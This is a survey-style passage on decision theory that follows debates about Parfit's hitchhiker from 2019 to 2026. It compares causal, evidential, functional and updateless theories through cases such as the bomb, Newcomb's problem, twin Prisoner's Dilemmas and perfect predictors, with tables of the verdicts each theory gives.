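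In January 2019, a commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the situations in which causal decision theorists do better are either impossible or rare. If the driver never made mistakes, no refuser would stand in the city with $1,000,000. If he is 99% accurate, ten refusers do for every 990 payers. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors, so such refusers do exist. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thought a better test was which theory gets better results over a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". He admitted that he could not prove this. In the hitchhiker's case, his test counts results only from her arrival in the city, so refusing is bound to win, while a defender of FDT counts from the desert, so paying is bound to win.

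In 2020 a reader quoted Schwarz another reply, by a LessWrong user called dxu. It argued that in some problems the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Someone who finds himself being blackmailed therefore shouldn't assume that he is real, because if he is going to refuse, he is very probably only a hypothetical version of himself. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The hitchhiker case helps him on this point, since the driver looked at the hitchhiker's face and did not run a simulation that she might be inside. But dxu's more general claim still holds for her, because her ride depended on what she would do in a city she might never have reached. Schwarz doesn't dispute that kind of fact, but he denies that it gives her a reason to pay.

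Schwarz's Procreation case resembles the hitchhiker's, with existence in place of the ride and misery in place of the fare. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents chose not to have children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his place would have none and be happier.

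A commenter objected in 2022 that this comparison is unfair, because not having children means a good life for the causal decision theorist and no life at all for the FDT agent. The same could be said of the hitchhiker, since in the city a causal decision theorist values refusing to pay at $1,000,000 and an FDT agent values it at $10,000. Another commenter, James, argued later that year that the father cannot have faced the same choice as the son, because the father's existence did not depend on it as the son's does. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice.

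### Certain outcomes and the bomb

MacAskill's main objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He thinks nobody needs a theory of expected value to see this. The traveller in the city appears to meet both conditions. She knows that she has had the ride and that she will have $999,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so paying violates the principle.

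Yudkowsky and Soares could object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever she counts as evidence, and that one could state a similar principle for near certainty.

In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would choose, and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor made mistakes only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

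Causal and evidential decision theorists take Right and pay $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left. She reasons that if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would save $100. Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as death in the desert, a loss of $1,000,000. Always taking Left then has an expected cost of a trillionth of a trillionth of $1,000,000, compared with about $100 for taking Right. Left has the lower expected cost unless she values her life at more than about $100 trillion trillion.

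Like this agent, a rescued traveller who pays can see how the prediction turned out, and she gives something up for the sake of a policy that was worth having before then. But she finds that the driver was right about her, as 990 in every 1,000 payers do, whereas an agent who takes Left with the bomb in front of her finds that the predictor was wrong, which almost never happens. The traveller also ends up roughly $10,000 better off than if the driver had left her to die, even if she pays about $989,899, the highest fare she would pay a driver with 99% accuracy, while the agent who takes Left suffers the worst outcome in the story.

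The difference would also show up if a timeless agent updated on what she saw before setting her output. In the city, she has a good reason to do whatever she expects to do, whereas with the bomb she has a reason to do the opposite. The more confident she was that she would take Right, the more she trusts the predictor, and the surer she is that Left would have been empty if she had been going to take it. So she takes Left. She attributes the bomb to a mistake, and takes Right, only if she had been almost completely certain that she would take Left.

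The bomb case is closer to those of the agent who leaves the $1,000 behind even when box B is empty and the victim who refuses to pay after the blackmailer's letter arrives. Both do badly because a predictor has misjudged them. Someone could therefore be horrified by taking Left and still think that the traveller should pay. But she could not appeal to Guaranteed Payoffs, which applies however accurate the predictor was and however small the loss. That principle would require her to keep the $1,000 rather than pay the driver, so she would have to reject it and find another reason for taking Right.

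Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who had read MacAskill's draft, answered in the comments that updateless decision theory (UDT) makes the aim clearer. An agent should follow the policy with the highest expected value according to the probabilities that define the problem. The predictor in the bomb story errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and Demski sees no reason to ignore that number once the agent sees the bomb. He thinks objecting to the agent who burns is like objecting to a good betting strategy because it sometimes loses. He also proposes that anyone stating a decision problem should give a definite account of how agents get into it, and should judge agents by how they do under that account. For the hitchhiker, the account includes the desert and the driver, so by that standard she should pay.

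MacAskill had objected that this standard gives absurd results in ordinary cases. Suppose an agent believed that she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. If she judges by her earlier beliefs, he argued, she will choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by her earlier beliefs is to choose whichever one she turns out to like, so she will choose hummus. The agent in Dai's urn example also keeps her original beliefs and still learns from the balls she has seen.

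The comparison with gambling is less convincing, because a gambler who has lost has usually already handed over his stake, while the traveller still has her $1,000. She is more like a gambler who made a sensible bet, lost, and could now leave without paying. Everyone agrees that the bet was good, but they disagree about whether he should pay if he cares only about money and nobody can catch him.

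Demski also describes the disagreement in game-theoretic terms. Game theorists often require a plan to be subgame-optimal, meaning that each choice must be the best one available when the player makes it. Unlike refusing to pay the driver, a policy of paying violates this requirement. Demski says that UDT in effect drops the requirement, whereas MacAskill's principle implies it when the player is certain of her position. Demski can argue that an agent who drops it does better as judged from the start, but MacAskill does not find that a compelling way to compare decision theories, and he doubts that FDT does well by that standard.

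Another commenter thought a version of the bomb objection does succeed if one wants a theory for humans. The story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, she naturally chose Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also has her take Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish agent could reason that nothing she does matters if she is the simulation, so she should take Right in case she is real. An agent following UDT cannot reason this way, because her values apply to whole histories of the world and do not single out anyone in them as herself.

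Someone replied that even a selfish agent would have wanted to commit to Left before she opened her eyes. The commenter agreed, but said she might object that she had made no such commitment and that, given her selfish values, it was now rational to take Right. The commenter knew no way to answer her except by showing that values like hers are wrong.

MacAskill proposes letting CDT assess agents, rules and dispositions as well as acts. He calls this global causal decision theory and mentions the hitchhiker as one of the cases it handles. On this view, it is good to be the sort of person who pays, but wrong to pay. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", but MacAskill doesn't, because the disposition is rational and the act is not, so no single thing is both. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares often recommend a procedure for making decisions and then present it as a rival to CDT, which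 is a standard for judging acts. He compares the two to the advice that helps a chess player win and the rule that settles who has won.

In the desert, global CDT recommends that the traveller turn herself into a payer, if she can. If she succeeds, she will pay in the city and, on MacAskill's account, act irrationally. Demski answered that distinguishing these levels does not block the argument for FDT. Given the choice, causal and evidential decision theorists would often select FDT for their future problems, while an FDT agent would keep her own theory. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policies, which should consist of the best acts. MacAskill does not accept that the levels have to match, and the hitchhiker is a simple case in which, on his account, they don't.

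### Plans, promises and honesty

Gauthier had defended paying long before FDT, without using functions or predictions. In one of his examples, taken from David Hume, two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each would do better with the other's help. The farmer whose crops ripen first gets help only if the other expects him to return it later, when helping will take work and gain him nothing. Greene shows that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's.

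Gauthier's general rule, as Greene states it, is that if following a plan maximises an agent's expected utility at some time, she should perform the later acts it includes when the time comes. Gauthier worked out the idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and returned to it in his essay *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of their theory. The traveller's best plan in the desert is to pay on arrival, so by Gauthier's rule she should pay.

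Greene points out that the rule doesn't settle when the traveller should assess her plans. The best plan is to pay if she assesses them before the driver judges her, but to refuse if she assesses them afterwards, in his car. Greene proposes assessing plans from the beginning. Christopher Meacham (2010) has the agent choose the plan that looks best according to her initial beliefs, which is close to UDT. Greene objects that she should choose the plan that looked best at an earlier time, not the one that looks best with less information.

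All three rules lead the traveller to pay, at least with a suitable starting point, but they also assume that an act is rational if it belongs to a plan that was rational to adopt. Parfit denied this. His islander had a good plan to ignore all threats, and following it killed two people over a coconut. A supporter of such a rule has to accept that following the plan to that death was rational, as an FDT agent accepts the bomb, or explain why the plan no longer applies.

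Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from 1990, depends on the agent having actually made a resolution. When she sees that a plan is best, she resolves to follow it, and she later does so even if another act would then be better. In the desert, the traveller hears the driver's offer before he judges her, so she can resolve to pay, and she later does. But suppose the driver had watched her through binoculars and decided before she knew he was there. She would have had no occasion to resolve to pay, so she would refuse in the city, and he would usually have foreseen this and driven on. Greene raises the same difficulty with Newcomb's problem, where the agent normally learns of the prediction only when she has to choose. An FDT agent would pay the driver in either case, provided that what he saw through the binoculars depended on her decision function.

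By 2026, some people sympathetic to FDT had begun to present it as an account of commitment. On this view, a person should commit now to acting, in each future situation, as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. She can then agree with MacAskill that paying is irrational and pay the driver anyway. This avoids the dispute over the word "rational", but it works only for someone who has already made the commitment and can keep it when the time comes, not for a traveller who first thinks about the matter in the city.

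Causal decision theorists have also appealed to commitment to defend their theory. Arntzenius and colleagues argued in 2004 that rational agents who do badly in such cases suffer because they cannot bind themselves, not because they are irrational. Greene replies that a traveller charming enough to talk any driver into a ride would also do well, yet when a driver leaves ordinary travellers to die because he expects them not to pay, nobody would say they died for lack of charm.

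Honesty is probably the most common reason a real traveller would pay. Schwarz suggests that evolution need not have produced agents who follow anything like FDT, because it could instead change what agents care about. A proud man would rather face ruin than give in to blackmail, and a prisoner who cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own will not betray the clone. A traveller who would feel as bad about cheating her rescuer as about losing $2,000 doesn't need an updateless or functional theory to get home.

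But giving the traveller a conscience changes the problem. The standard traveller cares only about safety and money, and guilt lowers the value of refusing. The driver can make the theories disagree again by charging her $3,000. She then values paying at $997,000 and refusing, guilt included, at $998,000. Some fare that she would gladly agree to in the desert will have this effect unless she values her honesty nearly as much as her life.

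Caring about other people does not by itself remove the difficulty either. Greene imagines a traveller who gives everyone's interests equal weight and wants to do as much good as possible. She may know of a better use for $1,000 than giving it to the driver. If so, she will keep it once she is safe, the driver will foresee this, and she will probably die in the desert, which is the worst outcome by her own standards. To avoid the problem, she has to value the payment itself, not only the good it does.

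James, the commenter who discussed Procreation, objected to solving such problems by changing what the agent wants. He treated thought experiments like unit tests, which programmers use to check parts of a program. Each theory supplies a strategy, which is scored on the problem. He argued that if a bad score can be fixed by giving the agent new desires, there is no standard left for comparing decision theories. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails all the tests in his post.

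Schwarz concedes that his causal decision theorist with concern for others would still take both boxes, but he thinks problems like Newcomb's practically never arise in a world like ours. Greene thinks the open kind, in which the agent knows what the other party predicted, is common. One of his examples involves only one person. A runner who cannot face her usual four laps tries to get herself out of the door by promising herself to run only three. She knows that after three laps she will probably decide a fourth is worth running, so the promise doesn't persuade her and she stays at home. The three laps correspond to the hitchhiker's ride, and stopping before the fourth corresponds to paying the driver, but the runner has no rescuer to be grateful to.

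## 2019–2026: separating the functional part from the updateless part

FDT differs from CDT in what the agent sets and in which beliefs she uses. Yudkowsky and Soares put the two changes into one equation, which makes it hard to see which one leads the traveller to pay the driver. Later writers treated them as separate choices. On their analysis, a traveller who sets her function's output but still updates on seeing the city refuses to pay, while a causal or evidential decision theorist pays if she stops updating and chooses a rule instead of an act.

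### Six theories

*Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, a LessWrong post by riceissa (2019), tries to pin down how TDT, UDT and FDT differ. It sorts theories by whether the agent chooses an act or a policy, whether she updates on what she observes, and what kind of supposition she uses to compare her options. In this classification, Dai's 2009 theory and FDT's main equation match on all three, and TDT differs from them only in that it updates.

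*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper 2020), a survey of decision problems that advanced AI systems might mishandle, also lists updating as a weakness separate from those peculiar to EDT and CDT. Its example is the transparent boxes problem, which Casper treats as the same problem as the hitchhiker.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies six decision theories. The paper is motivated by AI systems, which may actually meet their own doubles or accurate predictors because other agents can copy or inspect their code. In its graphs, every variable has a second node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to whatever influences it. The mechanism of an agent's act is her decision rule. For the hitchhiker, let D be what she does in the city and D̃ her rule for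 what to do there. The driver's judgement depends on D̃, and D depends on both D̃ and what she sees.

Each theory tells the agent to maximise a different quantity. U is her utility and Obs is what she has observed.

| Theory | What the agent maximises | Model she needs |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U ∣ D, Obs] | Probabilities only |
| CDT | E[U ∣ do(D), Obs] | Causal |
| Updateful FDT | E[U ∣ do(D), Obs] | Logical-causal |
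| Updateless EDT | E[U ∣ D̃] | Probabilities only |
| Updateless CDT | E[U ∣ do(D̃)] | Causal |
| FDT | E[U ∣ do(D̃)] | Logical-causal |

In a logical-causal model, changing an agent's rule also changes everything else that depends on the same computation, such as the choice of a twin who runs the same code. CDT and updateful FDT use the same formula and differ only in the model. To draw the graph for updateful FDT, MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow from D̃ (the rule) to D (the act), so that choosing an act changes the rule and, through it, the driver's judgement.

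MacDermott and colleagues give these verdicts on three problems:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Takes only box B | Takes both boxes | Co-operates |
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Updateful FDT | Takes only box B | Takes both boxes | Co-operates |
| Updateless EDT | Takes only box B | Takes only box B | Co-operates |
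| Updateless CDT | Takes only box B | Takes only box B | Defects |
| FDT | Takes only box B | Takes only box B | Co-operates |

The twin is an opponent with identical source code. The transparent boxes are in the version that matches the hitchhiker, so taking both boxes there means refusing to pay the driver and taking only box B means paying him. All three updateful theories refuse and all three updateless theories pay. It makes no difference in that column whether the theory is evidential, causal or functional. (One sentence in the paper has CDT take one box here, but the argument leading up to it and the table both give two.)

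### Updateful functional decision theory

Suppose the traveller follows updateful FDT and has just arrived in the city. To evaluate refusing, she sets her function's output to "refuse". Her graph has an arrow from that output to the driver's judgement, so her chance of having got the ride falls to 1%. Then she conditions on being in the city. That rules out the 99% of cases in which he drove off without her, leaving her certain that she got the ride, so refusing is worth $1,000,000. By the same steps, paying is worth $999,000, so she refuses.

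The driver's accuracy drops out of the sum. If he judges correctly with probability p, refusing is worth

(1 − p) × $1,000,000 / (1 − p) = $1,000,000

for any p below 1. Even a driver who misjudged one traveller in a million would not persuade her to pay. He would also almost never pick her up, since anyone who knows how she reasons can foresee the refusal. In the desert, her way of deciding would be worth $1 with such a driver, and a payer's would be worth about $998,999.

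This is the calculation of a timeless agent who holds the rescue fixed, and it still differs from the causal theorist's. An updateful FDT agent takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem and co-operates with her twin. She would also pay the driver if blindfolded, because she could not condition on seeing the city. So, like the evidential decision theorist, she would buy a blindfold in the desert.

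MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier updateful version of FDT, although they saw some similarity to a theory of the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's. But riceissa had already described TDT as updateful and functional, and Yudkowsky meant TDT to pay. The conflict comes from where the supposition sits in the formula. One formula for TDT that riceissa quotes weights each outcome by

P(output = a □→ outcome | s)

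where s is what the agent has observed. She conditions on s, and then asks what would have happened had her output been a. She can learn something about the driver from her rescue and still conclude that he would have left a refuser behind, so she usually pays. In the notation of the FDT paper, riceissa rewrites the weight as

P(outcome | OBS = s, output = a)

Now she counts only outcomes consistent with both the output and her being in the city, so she refuses to pay. The post presents the two as the same theory, but the hitchhiker pays under one and refuses under the other.

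The order of the steps also matters in XOR blackmail. In Casper's version, a blackmailer who is never wrong tells an agent that either she will send him $100 or she has a lesion that will harm her later in life, but not both. Suppose he sends this message only when it is true. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would prove that she does not have the lesion. MacDermott and colleagues remark that updateful FDT intuitively disagrees with EDT here. But by their formula, an agent who sets her output to "pay" and then conditions on the message also concludes that she does not have the lesion, so she pays too.

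The disagreement arises only if she first learns what she can from the message and then sets her output, leaving the lesion as it was. Paying the blackmailer then wastes $100, so she refuses. But an agent who follows that order will usually pay the driver, and in their table she doesn't. The reverse order has her pay the blackmailer and not the driver, so neither order fits both the table and the remark.

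*Operationalizing FDT*, a post by another LessWrong contributor, traced the ambiguity to the "do" operation. In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an agent's act is in her future, so she has no knowledge of it that the operation could erase. In a logical graph, however, "I am in town" lies downstream of "Does my algorithm pay?", and the hitchhiker has already seen that she is in town. A definition of "do" for such graphs must therefore specify whether the operation erases that knowledge. It must also specify whether the operation cuts the arrows leading into her output, as Pearl's intervention does.

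| | Keeps what she knows of downstream facts | Forgets downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the arrows into her output | Refuses | Pays |
| Leaves those arrows in place | Refuses (this is EDT) | Pays |

The contributor was unsure which of the two paying versions was better. Only the one that leaves the arrows in place also pays in a purely logical form of XOR blackmail.

A traveller can therefore pay without giving up updating altogether, if she forgets whatever depends on her own output. Unlike the agent in Yudkowsky's outline, she has an explicit rule for what to forget. This rule will not make her pay in counterfactual mugging when a digit of pi replaces the coin, because the digit does not depend on anything she decides. The contributor thinks she needs a separate commitment for that case. The same distinction separated the hitchhiker from counterfactual mugging in 2009.

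### A driver who never makes mistakes

The formula for updateful FDT is undefined if the driver is perfect. Setting the output to "refuse" gives the traveller no chance of the ride, so conditioning on the ride means dividing zero by zero. The causal decision theorist doesn't have this problem, because in her graph changing her act doesn't change the driver's judgement. She therefore values refusing at $1,000,000 however reliable he is.

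The two obvious fixes give different answers. The first treats the perfect driver as the limit of ever better drivers. Refusing is worth $1,000,000 with each of those drivers, so the traveller refuses. The second ignores any option without a defined value, which leaves only paying. Under the second fix, an updateful traveller would pay a perfect driver but refuse to pay one who was wrong once in a billion rides.

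In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), a LessWrong contributor pointed out that people on the forum generally agreed that one should pay a perfect driver, although the case was surprisingly hard to define. A perfect driver never rescues someone who would refuse to pay, so it is a contradiction to suppose that a refuser has reached the city. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the question of whether it is rational to refuse there is not yet clear.

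One response is to give the driver a tiny error rate. Suppose he draws a number from 1 to 10,000, takes everyone if it is 1, and otherwise judges perfectly. Even if he drew 120 today, we can easily imagine him drawing 1 and taking a refuser to the city. Judged from the desert, refusing is then worth $100 and paying is worth $999,000. The contributor objected that an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one. An updateful functional agent gives a stronger reason for caution, because refusing is undefined for it when the driver is perfect but becomes its best option with even the smallest error rate.

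Another response is to have the driver predict whether it would be logically coherent to place this traveller in the city, and leave her behind if it would not. But if a refuser's commitment concerns a situation that cannot arise, it is hard to say what she has committed to, since all contradictory situations seem alike.

The contributor's solution is to ask what the traveller's decision algorithm returns given an input that represents being in the city. The contributor says it is meaningless to ask what an agent would do in an impossible situation, but not to ask what she would do "given an impossible input". In the post, one procedure turns a sequence of observations, such as "desert, then town", into a number that stands for a model of the world, and the decision algorithm takes that number and returns an act. An algorithm that never pays returns "don't pay" on the number for the city,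 even though no agent who uses it will ever get there. The perfect driver only needs to know that output.

In an update, the contributor acknowledged that UDT already did something very similar. A program for the hitchhiker, written in the style of Dai's examples, calls S on the input "I am in the city" before determining whether she reaches the city, and the call returns an answer whether or not she does.

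MacDermott and colleagues draw from cases like this the general rule that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on her eventual decision. Some versions of the transparent boxes break this rule by having the predictor fill box B if and only if he predicts that the agent will take only that box. An agent who resolves to take only box B if and only if she sees it empty will prove him wrong whatever he does. Meacham had avoided the problem by forbidding such policies.

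Parfit's hitchhiker gives another reason for the rule. The driver has to predict whether the traveller would pay if he rescued her. If he predicted only whether she will in fact pay, he could abandon every traveller who would have paid and never be wrong, because travellers left in the desert pay nobody.

With the driver defined this way, updateless agents can handle a perfect predictor. Paying is worth $999,000 and refusing is worth nothing, so they pay. The definition doesn't help the updateful functional agent. She can now say what the driver predicts about a refuser, but she still has to condition on having been given a ride, which no refuser gets.

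### Updateless causal and evidential agents

In the city, an updateless causal decision theorist compares rules by their physical effects. She sets D̃ to "if in the city, pay". That rule was in her head when the driver looked at her, and it showed in her face, so he took her with probability 99%. The rule has an expected value of $989,010, compared with $10,000 for the rule of refusing. She therefore pays, without having to suppose that a mathematical function returned a different output.

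A causal theorist pays the driver only if she compares rules instead of acts and also stops conditioning on being in the city. If she compares rules but still conditions on being in the city, the rule of refusing is worth $1,000,000 and she refuses. If she stops conditioning on it but still compares acts, she holds the driver's judgement fixed and refuses. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that an agent who wants to act as she would have precommitted to act must choose a rule and also stop conditioning on her observations. In this case, an evidential theorist pays if she only stops conditioning on being in the city, because her act is evidence of her rule.

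The updateless evidential theorist asks how travellers with each rule tend to fare. Those whose rule is to pay have a 99% chance of a ride, and those whose rule is to refuse have a 1% chance, so she gets the same two totals. She could in principle get these chances from a record of past travellers and their rules, without a causal graph.

Updateless CDT undercuts part of the case for FDT in the hitchhiker. MacDermott and colleagues note that it avoids FDT's problem of finding the logical dependences, because an experimenter can assign decision rules to people at random and observe the results. In the desert, this would mean giving each traveller, before the driver arrives, a rule for what to do in the city, then counting how many travellers with each rule he rescues. MacDermott and colleagues also think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree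 only on problems that philosophers suspect are ill-defined.

The functional part matters in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent observes nothing before she chooses. The payoffs used here come from a variant of the problem in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). Each player gets 3 if both co-operate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An FDT agent regards her twin's policy as following from the same code as hers, so she co-operates, because a policy of co-operating gives her 3 and a policy of defecting gives her 2.

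The updateless causal theorist regards the twins' policies as two physical things with a common cause, so changing hers would not change her twin's. If her twin co-operates with probability p, her expected payoff is 3p from co-operating and 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p from defecting, so she defects whatever p is. The updateless evidential theorist co-operates, because her own policy is nearly conclusive evidence about her twin's.

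A variant of the hitchhiker case shows the same difference. Suppose the driver cannot read faces, but has already taken the traveller's exact twin to the city and seen whether she paid. He gives the traveller a ride if her twin paid. The updateless causal theorist reasons that her own rule has no effect on what her twin did earlier. She therefore compares r × $999,000 for paying with r × $1,000,000 for refusing, where r is her chance of the ride, and refuses. The FDT agent sets the output of the decision procedure she shares with her twin, so she pays. The case of the square-jawed payers provides another contrast, because there the driver relies on a trait that a gene happens to link to paying.

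| How the driver judges her | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her expression | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| By what her twin did in the city | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| By the shape of her jaw | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

In the last row, the updateless evidential theorist pays because having a rule of paying is evidence that her jaw has a favorable shape. If her original beliefs already include the shape of her jaw, her rule gives her no further evidence about it, and she refuses. This case has the same structure as the smoking problem, and MacDermott and colleagues set aside cases of this kind when they called updateless EDT an adequate substitute.

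The first row also needs a condition for CDT about how far back the agent goes when she sets her rule. Cooper and colleagues note that if a predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes from any point of view after she is born. Similarly, an updateless causal theorist pays the driver only if she evaluates her rules from a time before the driver looked at her. FDT doesn't depend on such a date, because a function returns the same output on a given input whenever anyone computes it.

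Evidential reasoning has attracted recent work partly because it avoids suppositions about functions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a framework for agents that learn to predict a world they are part of. Such an agent conditions its predictions on the act it is considering, and its beliefs about its own policy are linked to its beliefs about other agents that work as it does. The paper claims that this captures some of the core intuitions of FDT without logical counterfactuals. From that description, twins who reason this way should co-operate. But a hitchhiker who reasons this way would apparently still refuse to pay, because she conditions on her next act to work out its future consequences, and by then the ride is in the past.

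### The costs of ignoring evidence

An agent may lose by ignoring an observation. Suppose that on arrival the driver shows the traveller conclusive proof that he gives everyone a ride. Any updateful traveller then keeps her $1,000. She keeps it even under the version of FDT that discards downstream facts, because the driver's policy does not depend on her output.

An updateless traveller still has to consider other drivers she might have met, such as one who would rescue only travellers who would pay even after seeing such proof. If she originally thought this kind of driver was more than 1/999 as likely as the generous kind, she pays the generous one. By her original beliefs, this policy is good across all the drivers she might have met. But she gives up $1,000 because of a driver she knows she didn't meet, which is the same sacrifice as paying in counterfactual mugging. How often she does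 so depends on how good her original beliefs were.

*Operationalizing FDT* tells the agent never to update on observations, which goes further than forgetting downstream facts. Its author regrets this, but adopts it for a reason unrelated to the hitchhiker. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the sleeper wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Suppose someone offers her a bet on tails at each waking. If she updates by counting wakings, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. If she also counts the bets at both tails wakings as results of her decision, she doubles the weight of tails again and accepts odds of 4 to 1. Judged before the toss, the bet is worth taking only at odds up to 2 to 1.

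Evidential and FDT agents both have this problem because they count the acts of all their copies as consequences of one choice. Not updating removes one of the two doublings, but the agent's beliefs about the world then never change from their starting values. She learns only in the sense that she bets differently after different observations, as Dai's agent does with the urn. She may also revise her opinion of a mathematical claim after working through an argument in her head, but not after reading the answer off a calculator. The post calls the boundary between these two cases "arbitrary and ugly".

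The hitchhiker makes only one choice, so she has no copies whose acts she could count twice. Her reason to stop updating is the one the LessWrong writers began with, that a traveller who expects to update will want, before the driver sees her, to change how she decides. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents "tile", meaning that they keep their properties over time. It sketches basic results for expected utility maximisers, including several versions of updateless decision theory. An updateful FDT agent does not tile in the desert, because there she would pay to become someone who does not update on seeing the city.

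Cooper and colleagues offer another way out, in which a causal decision theorist still updates but draws a different conclusion from what she sees. In Newcomb's problem, she might be inside a simulation the predictor is running to find out what she will do. If so, taking only box B causes the predictor to fill it. If she gives even odds to being the simulation, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. They suggest she might identify with the prediction in this way even if nobody literally simulates her, on the ground that only the prediction's function matters.

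The same method applies to the hitchhiker if we model the driver as simulating her arrival in the city 98% of the time and otherwise tossing a fair coin, which makes him right 99% of the time. If she expects to pay, there are on average 0.98 simulated arrivals for every 0.99 real ones, so she thinks it about 49.7% likely that she is the simulation. If she is, paying gets the real traveller a ride and leaves her with $999,000. If she isn't, paying costs $1,000. The expected gain from paying is about $497,000, against an expected loss of about $500. If she expects to refuse, real arrivals are so rare that she is almost certainly the simulation, and paying looks even better. So she pays, by ordinary causal reasoning, as long as she cares about the real traveller.

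Theories of self-locating belief differ on how confident she should be that she is a simulation. If the predictor is right 75% of the time, Cooper and colleagues get a probability of one quarter from one theory and one third from another. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that was best beforehand is always among those a causal theorist using a generalised form of the second theory will accept.

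Schwarz, who was sure that he was real, would reject the premise, and it is a lot for the traveller to accept if the driver merely glanced at her face. The method also requires the prediction to vary continuously with the agent's probability of performing each act. A driver who takes her only if she is more than 50% likely to pay does not meet this condition, because his decision jumps at 50%. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always reconcile CDT with the best policy.
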